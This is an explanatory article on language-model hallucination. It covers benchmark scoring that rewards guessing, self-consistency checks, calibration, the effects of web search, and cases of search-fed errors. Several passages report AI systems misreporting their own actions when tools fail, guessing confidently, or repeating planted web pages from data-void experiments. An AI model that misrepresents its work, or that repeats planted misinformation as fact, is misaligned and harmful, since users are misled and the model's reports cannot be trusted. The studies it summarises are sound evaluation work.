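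Under the new instruction, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. More than nine out of ten of the extra attempts were wrong, which suggests that it had mostly been right to decline those questions before.

### Answering twice and comparing

DeepSeek-V3's three different dates suggest a simple check, since a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the fact. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this check on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and compared its two answers. If it judged them consistent, the first one counted. Otherwise, the model declined to answer.

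| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The error rates come from subtracting one published score from another, so they could be off by a point. The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It missed errors that a model made both times. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

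When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The check helped even without a penalty, because the researchers then had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

Stating the rule also changed how the models behaved without the check. When graders took off a point for each error without telling the model, GPT-5 scored 0.05. When the prompt included the rule, GPT-5 declined to answer more often and scored 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

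### Doubts about the remedy

Those negative scores point to a weakness in the proposal. A penalty rewards a model for declining when its confidence is below 75%, but the model can follow that rule only if it can identify those cases. The simulation by Yona and colleagues shows how many right answers a model may have to withhold when it can't. Better scoring doesn't give a model the ability to identify them, though it might encourage developers to work on it.

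Ordinary users also don't state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could learn to decline when a prompt announces a threshold but keep guessing when someone just asks for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could set a different penalty for each question, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. But then someone has to decide how bad each error is, and Kalai and colleagues think it's easier to agree on a threshold that everyone can see, even an arbitrary one.

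Many replies are also hard to classify as simply right, wrong or "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday, and a biography may be mostly right. Kalai and colleagues say they kept their three categories simple on purpose, and they would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the tests. The mathematics shows that guessing maximises accuracy, but it doesn't establish that accuracy scores are the main reason models guess. The experiment measured how scoring rules rank finished models and didn't test how training under those rules would change them. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can accept a lower leaderboard score instead of favouring guessing. People who rate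 replies during post-training may also favour a definite answer over an honest refusal. The proposal still seems worth adopting because it takes little effort and removes a bad incentive, but it may reduce hallucinations less than the argument implies.

### A default to decline

Post-training does teach models to decline some questions. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing why it would not say which sport the obscure "Michael Batkin" plays.

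The question activated features related to sport, which pushed the model towards naming a sport, and a group of "can't answer" features, which pushed it towards an apology. The "can't answer" features had the stronger effect, so the model apologised. They are also active when the assistant objects to the premise of a question, so they may also matter for questions like the one about cow eggs.

The "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to be on whenever a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated others that represent known people and known answers. Those features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model wrote "Basketball".

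The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently arbitrary sport, which Anthropic reports was quite consistently chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

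The mechanism misfired on the question about Andrej Karpathy's papers because his name partly activated the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team who is less well known than Karpathy, the model replied that it could not name one confidently. The more strongly the researchers activated those features for Batson, the more readily the model made something up about him too.

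A switch that responds to familiar names doesn't reliably indicate whether the model has learned a rare fact about the person. A researcher's name may appear thousands of times in the training text, on papers and conference programmes, while the birthday appears once or never. The model is most likely to attempt an answer it hasn't learned in cases like this. This may have happened with Kalai's birthday, but nobody has traced how DeepSeek-V3 produced its reply, and DeepSeek may not have trained it to decline in the same way.

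The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, which they think is a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Other researchers had already found features for known and unknown names using a different method, so the general idea doesn't depend on this one study.

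### How well models judge their own chances

To decline at the right times, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. A study in *Memory & Cognition* compared chatbots' estimates of their own performance with people's. According to Bittel, in the Carnegie Mellon University article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the researchers asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. They asked both groups to estimate their scores before and after each task.

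People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Trent Cash, who led the study, gave the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. The chatbots did not adjust in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini, the extreme case, predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

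The researchers collected data over two years, while the companies updated the chatbots, so the problem was not limited to one version. But those models are now old, and recognising a sketch is a different task from recalling a date. A model that cannot estimate its score on a whole batch of questions may still give a useful estimate of whether it can recall a particular fact. Cash advises asking a chatbot how confident it is. A high figure means little, but a low one is a good reason not to trust the answer.

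More capable models are not necessarily better at declining to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature paper by Zhou and colleagues, compared older and newer models from several families. The larger models, and those trained more to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions. They got more right overall, but also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided. OpenAI suggests one reason in its summary of the work on guessing. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

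Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on which models state their confidence along with each answer. In mid-2025 no model scored above 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading calibration error as a hallucination rate. A model that always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong, but if they were all right it would have the worst possible calibration without ever hallucinating.

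### Rates from 4% to 59%

AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong guesses. It has 6,000 questions across six fields, and its main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 means that guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be right. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) justifies the penalty by arguing that scoring without one encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question.

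In the results from October and November 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis reported the three lower rates in late October and the highest in its November post on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

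These rates are again shares of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. If two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, the one with a 59% rate would give about 24 wrong answers and decline about 16 questions, while the one with a 4% rate would give about 2 wrong answers and decline about 38.

News reports have mixed up the denominators. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which by that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It answered 88% of those wrongly, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from 54 gives about 13, which matches its published score.

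A model can have very good recall and still have a high hallucination rate. In a set of results from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at maximum effort, with 67%, and gave it a main score of 43. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 24%, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. The lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

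The main score, which counts both right and wrong answers, has improved quickly. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it had the best score, 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. Some of the improvement comes from models recalling more facts. The lowest rates among leading models have also fallen, from 17% in an earlier set of 2026 results to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so at least one developer has taught a strong model to decline most questions it can't answer.

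Developers' own figures can look much lower. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). It also changed the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a later model and a different test, so these figures don't contradict it.

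A model that can search the web may find a birthday it never learned. But some birthdays are not online, and a search can miss one that is. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search fails, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

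## Short factual questions with and without web search

A model that can't recall the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's date of birth, 24 June 1896, may find it on a web page. How much searching helps depends on how often the model finds such a page and how often it would have been wrong without searching.

### From question to cited answer

Retrieval usually starts with a decision to search. A model with a search tool can generate either an answer or a request to the tool, and the choice is made by the same process that generates every other token. Developers can also give part of the decision to another program. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT used what OpenAI calls a router to send each question to a suitable model, partly according to whether the question needed tools. Simpler systems search for every question.

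The model then writes a query, such as "Mohammed Racim date of birth". Some questions need more than one query. To find the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, a model may first have to look up who he was.

The search engine ranks pages or passages by how well they match the query. An older method called BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Racim" counts for more than "date". Newer programs turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and favour the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's, so they can match "born in" with "date of birth". Neither method checks whether a passage is true, so a page with the wrong birthday can rank as high as one with the right birthday.

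Software adds the top search results to the model's input. These may be whole pages or only the short extracts that search engines show under each link. An extract can leave out the table or footnote needed to answer the question, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard*, a test of long answers with citations.

Finally, the model writes its answer a, given both the question q and the retrieved text d, so P(a | q) has become P(a | q, d). When the text contains "24 June 1896", the attention layers can carry that date into the answer. But the model can ignore the text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) cites earlier studies in which models did this and answered from memory stored in their parameters. The model also generates its citations, so it can cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't support.

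A model can read its search results and search again. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same search engine and a set of hard questions. Each model averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question.

The method is older than ChatGPT. Its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues about a system that looked up passages in Wikipedia. In 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web, open pages and cite them.

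### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

The question about Racim comes from SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A human trainer wrote each question with a short answer and a link to a supporting page. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

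The questions are hard on purpose. Trainers looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one reply was wrong. The final set has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). In 2024, without search, GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Because the questions were selected this way, those figures are weak evidence of how often GPT-4o was wrong in ordinary use.

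ChatGPT grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. They also had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and ChatGPT marked 56 of those answers wrong. ChatGPT had misgraded 15 of the 56, and in another 13 the trainer had misread a source or answered incompletely. The other 28 revealed faults in the test. For example, one question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in both 2014 and 2015. With about 3% of the questions faulty, even a model that always answered correctly would score about 97%.

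SimpleQA favours search because OpenAI started every question from a web page that gives the answer. The test therefore can't include facts that nobody has put online, such as some people's birthdays. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### SimpleQA with search on

With web search, GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right, according to figures that Fan and colleagues quote. OpenAI reports that without search, the model got 55% right and 40% wrong. Search therefore cut its error rate from 40% to at most 5%, and some of the remaining errors are probably due to SimpleQA's faulty questions.

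This is a close match but not a controlled experiment, because the two scores come from different reports and the testers may have used different settings. The comparison for GPT-4o is looser because the 90% that Fan and colleagues report is for GPT-4o Search Preview, a separate version that OpenAI made for searching. Ordinary GPT-4o's score without web access also rose between tests, from 38% in the 2024 paper to 44% in the GPT-5 system card. But a difference of a few points between versions can't account for a gain of about 50 points.

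*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and corrects many of its faults. The original included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Its grader also marked some near misses as wrong, such as 8,333 United Nations volunteers when the reference answer was 8,282. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Haas and colleagues also dropped questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their content, so the remaining questions may be easier to answer by searching.

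Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, getting 55% right without tools. They write that turning tools on gives nearly perfect results, so they recommend the test only for measuring parametric memory. They publish no figures for the results with tools.

### Google's FACTS tests

Google's FACTS suite tests parametric memory with one set of questions and search with another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 31% right on the first and 73% on the second. These scores don't isolate the effect of search, because the questions are different and Cheng and colleagues selected them in different ways. For the memory test, they kept questions that five models with public weights had all failed without search. The search test has more complicated questions, such as what the birth years of three Olympic boxers add up to.

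Cheng and colleagues report one comparison that used the same questions with and without search. The questions take two steps to answer. For example, one asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to "the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978", so the model must first identify the drug. The Gemini models available at the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. This 8-point gain is small compared with the gains on SimpleQA, where a single page usually states the answer.

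The search questions exclude every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. With search, the same model got 60% of the remaining questions right. The rise from 0% to 60% overstates how much search helps, because the model might have got some of these questions right on a second try without searching. The selection also removed every question on which search could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

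| Test and model | Right, search off | Right, search on | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 95% | The two scores come from different reports |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 38% or 44% | 90% | The version of the model |
| FACTS two-step questions, Gemini | 30% | 38% | No other difference reported |
| FACTS search questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0%, by selection | 60% | Google removed the questions it got right with search off |
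| FACTS memory and search tests, Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% | The questions |

Models with search still have to decide when to decline to answer. On the FACTS search questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 84% right and about 12% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 17% of the questions, so it got fewer right (73%) but also slightly fewer wrong (about 10%).

### Famous and obscure subjects

An older experiment isolates the effect of retrieval better. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by filling in templates such as "Who was the director of…?" with subjects from a public database of facts. They measured how well known each subject was by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They then asked ten models the questions, with and without a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

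With the retrieved paragraph, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. The gain was modest because retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong.

| Answer without retrieval | Answer with retrieval | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
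| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

GPT-3 answered some questions correctly from memory but got them wrong when given a retrieved paragraph. In most of these cases, the paragraph didn't contain the right answer.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed pages, GPT-3 got 19% right without retrieval. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 2.7 billion weights, did better when it was given the retrieved paragraph. For famous subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval. These results fit what Kalai and colleagues found about facts that appear only once in the training text.

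Mallen and colleagues then tried retrieving a paragraph only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version of this method also used background passages written by GPT-3. It answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all the questions alike. Smaller models gained little because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that they needed it almost every time.

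The 10% of spoiled answers is not a reliable estimate for current assistants, because GPT-3 received a single paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while a current assistant can read several pages and search again. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) tested how well models detected and corrected false statements with and without search results. Search helped overall, and here too the weaker models gained more, while stronger ones gained little. Weaker models could still do worse with search than the best models did without it.

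### When the same search helps one model and harms another

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a search finds a passage with the right answer for 90% of questions. The model misreads the passage in 3% of those cases. For the other 10% of questions the search finds nothing useful, and the model answers half of them wrongly. Its error rate is

0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.027 + 0.05 = 0.077, or 7.7%.

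With search, the model gets 77 out of 1,000 questions wrong. If it would have got 400 wrong without search, then search has reduced the number of errors by 323, but if it would have got only 50 wrong, search has added 27.

About two thirds of the 77 errors come from the 100 questions for which the search found nothing useful. The search would have to find the right passage about 96% of the time to bring the error rate below 5%, the rate without search. Alternatively, the model could learn to ignore useless passages and answer from memory. If it then got 5% of those 100 questions wrong instead of 50%, its overall error rate would be 3.2%, lower than without search.

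The same formula applies to GPT-3 on PopQA, where the results were much worse. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 42% of questions. From the table above, GPT-3 erred on about 16% of those and about 90% of the rest, which gives an overall error rate of 59%, compared with 66% without retrieval. Most of the errors again came from paragraphs without the answer, which were far more common here.

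Training can change what a model does when a search fails. OpenAI switched off the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then counted the replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it could not complete a task.

### From short answers to long ones

SimpleQA gives no marks for explanations. Under the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues publish, only the direct answer matters, and the grader should ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference answer. A model could give Racim's correct birthday, invent a story about how historians established it, and still get full credit.

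Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model that gives accurate short answers also gives accurate long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes testing this directly by asking a model five short questions separately, then combining them into one long question and checking whether the model gives the same facts.

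When OpenAI released GPT-5, it tested long answers with search off and on. The prompts came from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular things, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts call for biographies. Another model, o3, split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The error rates below come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

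| Wrong claims, search off → on | Concepts | People, places and other things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Search helped most with biographies, which tend to be full of dates and places that may have appeared only a few times in a model's training data. It helped least with broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with search than without it. Choosing a better model mattered as much as using search. Except on biographies, o3 with search made several times as many errors as GPT-5-thinking without it.

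Error rates were higher on prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT. In another OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22%. Both models could browse the web, so these results show that errors remain with search but not how many errors search prevented.

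OpenAI's figures for newer models are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate from an internal test, but two Stanford researchers found "barely any details about the evaluation" in the model's system card, not even the number of test items. Fortune also quotes a disclaimer in the launch post that scores are "the maximum at any effort". With so little documentation, readers can't tell how much search contributed to the hallucination rate.

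### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* is a harder test of long answers. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions after each. They told the models being tested to cite sources for factual claims. A judging program then fetched the sources, including PDFs, and checked a sample of claims against them. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, the judge instead looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and scored each reply as a whole.

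They ran two models with search off and on, using the same questions and each company's default search settings.

| Hallucination rate, search off → on | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34% → 36% | 45% → 33% |
| Research questions | 75% → 53% | 84% → 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% → 49% | 86% → 29% |
| Programming | 32% → 16% | 26% → 29% |
| Average | 54% → 38% | 60% → 30% |

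Search reduced the average error rate for both models, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming. Both increases could be due to chance. More reasoning made a bigger difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers than search did. Without search, its error rate on legal cases was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little and 34% with a medium amount.

These rates are far above GPT-5-thinking's rate of about 1% on biographies, partly because a true claim counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't support it. Without search, the models also had to cite sources from memory, which they do badly. In a separate test on literature reviews, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

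On the research questions, search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but most of the unsupported claims only for Claude. Wrong references fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. Fan and colleagues think unsupported claims remained partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read online.

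In one of their examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when Wei and colleagues had required answers that don't change. A user who clicked the link would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read part of it to discover the error.

Search can also appear to support a wrong answer. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied AI agents that recommend "skills", which are add-ons for such agents. With search on, 49% of the distinct skill names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested did not exist, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the invented names were plausible phrases that a search could find somewhere on the web, even though no skill had that name.

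*HalluHard* comes closest to testing explanations with search off and on, because many of its questions ask how or why something works. One question is how statisticians handle patients who leave a study before its outcome is known. But the judge checks claims one at a time, and an explanation can fail even when its separate claims are true. For example, a search would easily confirm that dirt shows more on dark surfaces, the reason given for the claim that black luggage gets dirtier.

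## Melted eggs and invented idioms: when search supplies the error

Heating an egg makes it set, so an egg can't melt. In September 2023, Google answered "yes" to people who searched for "can you melt eggs". It had taken the answer from a web page, where a language model had written it. Search often corrects errors from a model's parametric memory, but it can also supply new ones. It may find a page that is wrong, or find nothing relevant and leave the model to answer anyway.

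### The melted egg

The question-and-answer site Quora had begun placing answers from a version of ChatGPT above some of those written by people. On a page titled "Can you melt an egg?", ChatGPT answered that "yes, an egg can be melted", usually on a stove or in a microwave. Just below, a person had written that heating an egg is not like melting ice or metal, according to We Got This Covered's *Can you melt eggs?* People more often ask about melting butter or chocolate, and ChatGPT may have given an answer that suits those.

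Quora pages rank high in Google's results. Google took its featured snippet, a short extract shown above the links, from a Quora page on whether you can melt eggs, and it used ChatGPT's answer, which was yes, instead of the human one. Tyler Glaiel, a game designer, posted a screenshot. AIPressRoom's *Google's Search AI Says You Can Melt Eggs*, a repost of a Futurism report, says that Google's experimental AI search also answered yes when Futurism asked it the same question, then added a few sentences about how eggs coagulate.

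Benj Edwards wrote about the error for the technology site Ars Technica and included the sentence "No, eggs cannot be melted" in case Google indexed his article. Google did, and the article became the new source of the featured snippet. But at first the snippet quoted the false claim about melting an egg on a stove or in a microwave, without the surrounding text that called it a mistake. This second error came from Google's ordinary snippet, not its AI search, so even without a chatbot, a search engine can take a false claim from an article correcting it and present it as true.

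Quora's chatbot, the snippet and the AI search all soon gave correct answers. Google told Futurism that its AI search could reflect "inaccuracies that exist on the web at large". In this case, the inaccuracy came from another language model. Before the corrections, a user who compared the three sources would have found them in agreement, but all three were apparently repeating one generated answer.

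### Rocks and glue

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries, written by a language model, at the top of its search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of strange answers. The answers included advice to eat at least one small rock a day and to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Fortune (2024) traced the glue advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

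Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about these incidents, attributes the rocks answer to a "data void", a subject with little good information online. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. The satirical newspaper The Onion had published a joke article on the subject, and a geology software company had republished it on its website. The AI Overview linked to that page and reported its content accurately.

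The company also wrote that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It said it had made more than a dozen changes, such as better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and on advice from forum users.

*The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites a report by The Verge that in June Google still gave the glue answer when asked how much glue to add to pizza. Its source was now a Business Insider article about the original mistake, so news coverage of the error had led Google to repeat it, as with the melted egg. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared.

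### How a question selects its pages

A false premise in a question can skew the search results before the model reads them. Thousands of accurate web pages discuss what people should eat, but dietitians have no reason to write about how many rocks to eat. The page that best matches that question is therefore one whose writer accepted the premise or pretended to, and this could happen even if nearly everything on the web about food were true. A search about cow eggs could go wrong in the same way, since biologists rarely write that cows don't lay them.

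The premise then reaches the model twice, in the user's question and in the retrieved page. A question such as "Is it dangerous to swallow stones?" would probably have led to medical pages instead.

Sometimes no page fits the premise of a search. In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews would explain a saying they had just made up if they searched for it with the word "meaning" added. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice". Google said it meant that you can't trick someone a second time after tricking them once, according to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*. That explanation resembles the familiar saying "fool me once, shame on you".

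The false premise here is that the phrase is an established saying, which the word "meaning" implies. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) invented more phrases and got equally confident explanations. The same results page reported that Google had found no match for the exact phrase.

Google replied that for "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available. That is reasonable for a list of links, where a reader can see that none contains the phrase, but a written summary hides this. The answers also fit badly with what Google said the year before, that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" because they show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer did have a supporting page, but the badger phrase had none.

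### An update that never happened

Most adults can tell that they shouldn't eat rocks, but some errors take a specialist to notice. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, who advises companies on ranking well in search results, describes asking Perplexity, an AI search service, for the latest news in her field. It wrongly reported that Google had just released the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a broad change to the way Google ranks pages.

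Ray knew that Google had not named its core updates for years. Perplexity's two citations led to marketing agencies' blogs, where she found what she judged to be AI-generated articles about a Google update that had never happened. In April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI features were still explaining how the update had changed search rankings. When Ray questioned a model further, it seemed to have the information that the update did not exist. ChatGPT had similarly both endorsed and disputed the central idea of homeopathy.

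Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated websites copy it, and the copies then give AI search tools something to cite. She did not trace who copied whom, but an experiment by Jon Goodey shows a similar process. Goodey produces a newsletter with AI, and he noticed that a draft described a March 2026 core update that did not exist. He published it anyway to see whether anyone would object. As Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports, his article reached the first page of Google's results and an AI Overview presented the update as fact. Other websites then published detailed articles about it, and one added an invented "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter". (Ray mentions a real core update in March 2026, which would have made the invented details harder to spot.)

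Copied reports make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a website is twice as likely to report an update if the update is real as if it is not. If five websites report it independently, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 2⁵, or 32. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds only double. A search tool that counts five matching pages without checking their sources treats copied reports as independent ones.

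### Planted pages

In January 2026 Ray published an article on her blog about another fictitious update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated it. When she asked about the pizza, the reply connected her invented detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but added that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications.

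Ray's site was well known in her field, so the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on a personal website with few visitors. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, based on an invented contest, and put himself first. Google's AI and ChatGPT both repeated it within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that search data for the topic is a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition. Google made the same point to the BBC and said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for such data voids. Ray objected that the feature had already been in public use for two years.

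The company Ahrefs invented a paperweight brand called Xarumei, spread conflicting stories about it, and asked eight AI services 56 questions. PPC Land reports that almost all of the services used the false stories, even though the brand's official website denied them. A critic argued that Ahrefs had misread its results, since an invented brand has no reputation and a model therefore has little basis for favoring its website over any other page.

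These tests each involved one or two invented subjects. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 subjects on which the web had little reliable information. They published one page about each subject, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those subjects. Material from the planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited it included a warning, so about 22% of all answers repeated planted material without one. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

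Planting a page doesn't always work. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes another experiment in which four search tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but most of the other planted topics had little effect. All these figures also apply only to people who ask about the planted subject, so they don't measure the share of ordinary answers that rely on such pages.

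### When the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer

The badger phrase is an extreme example of a search that finds nothing useful. Google researchers studied more ordinary examples in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They call retrieved text sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with the question of which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. One that explains what a 404 error is and lists common causes is on topic but insufficient. The story about the room is a myth, but the CERN passage still counts as sufficient, as does the joke about eating rocks, because the definition requires only that the text give an answer,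 not that the answer be true.

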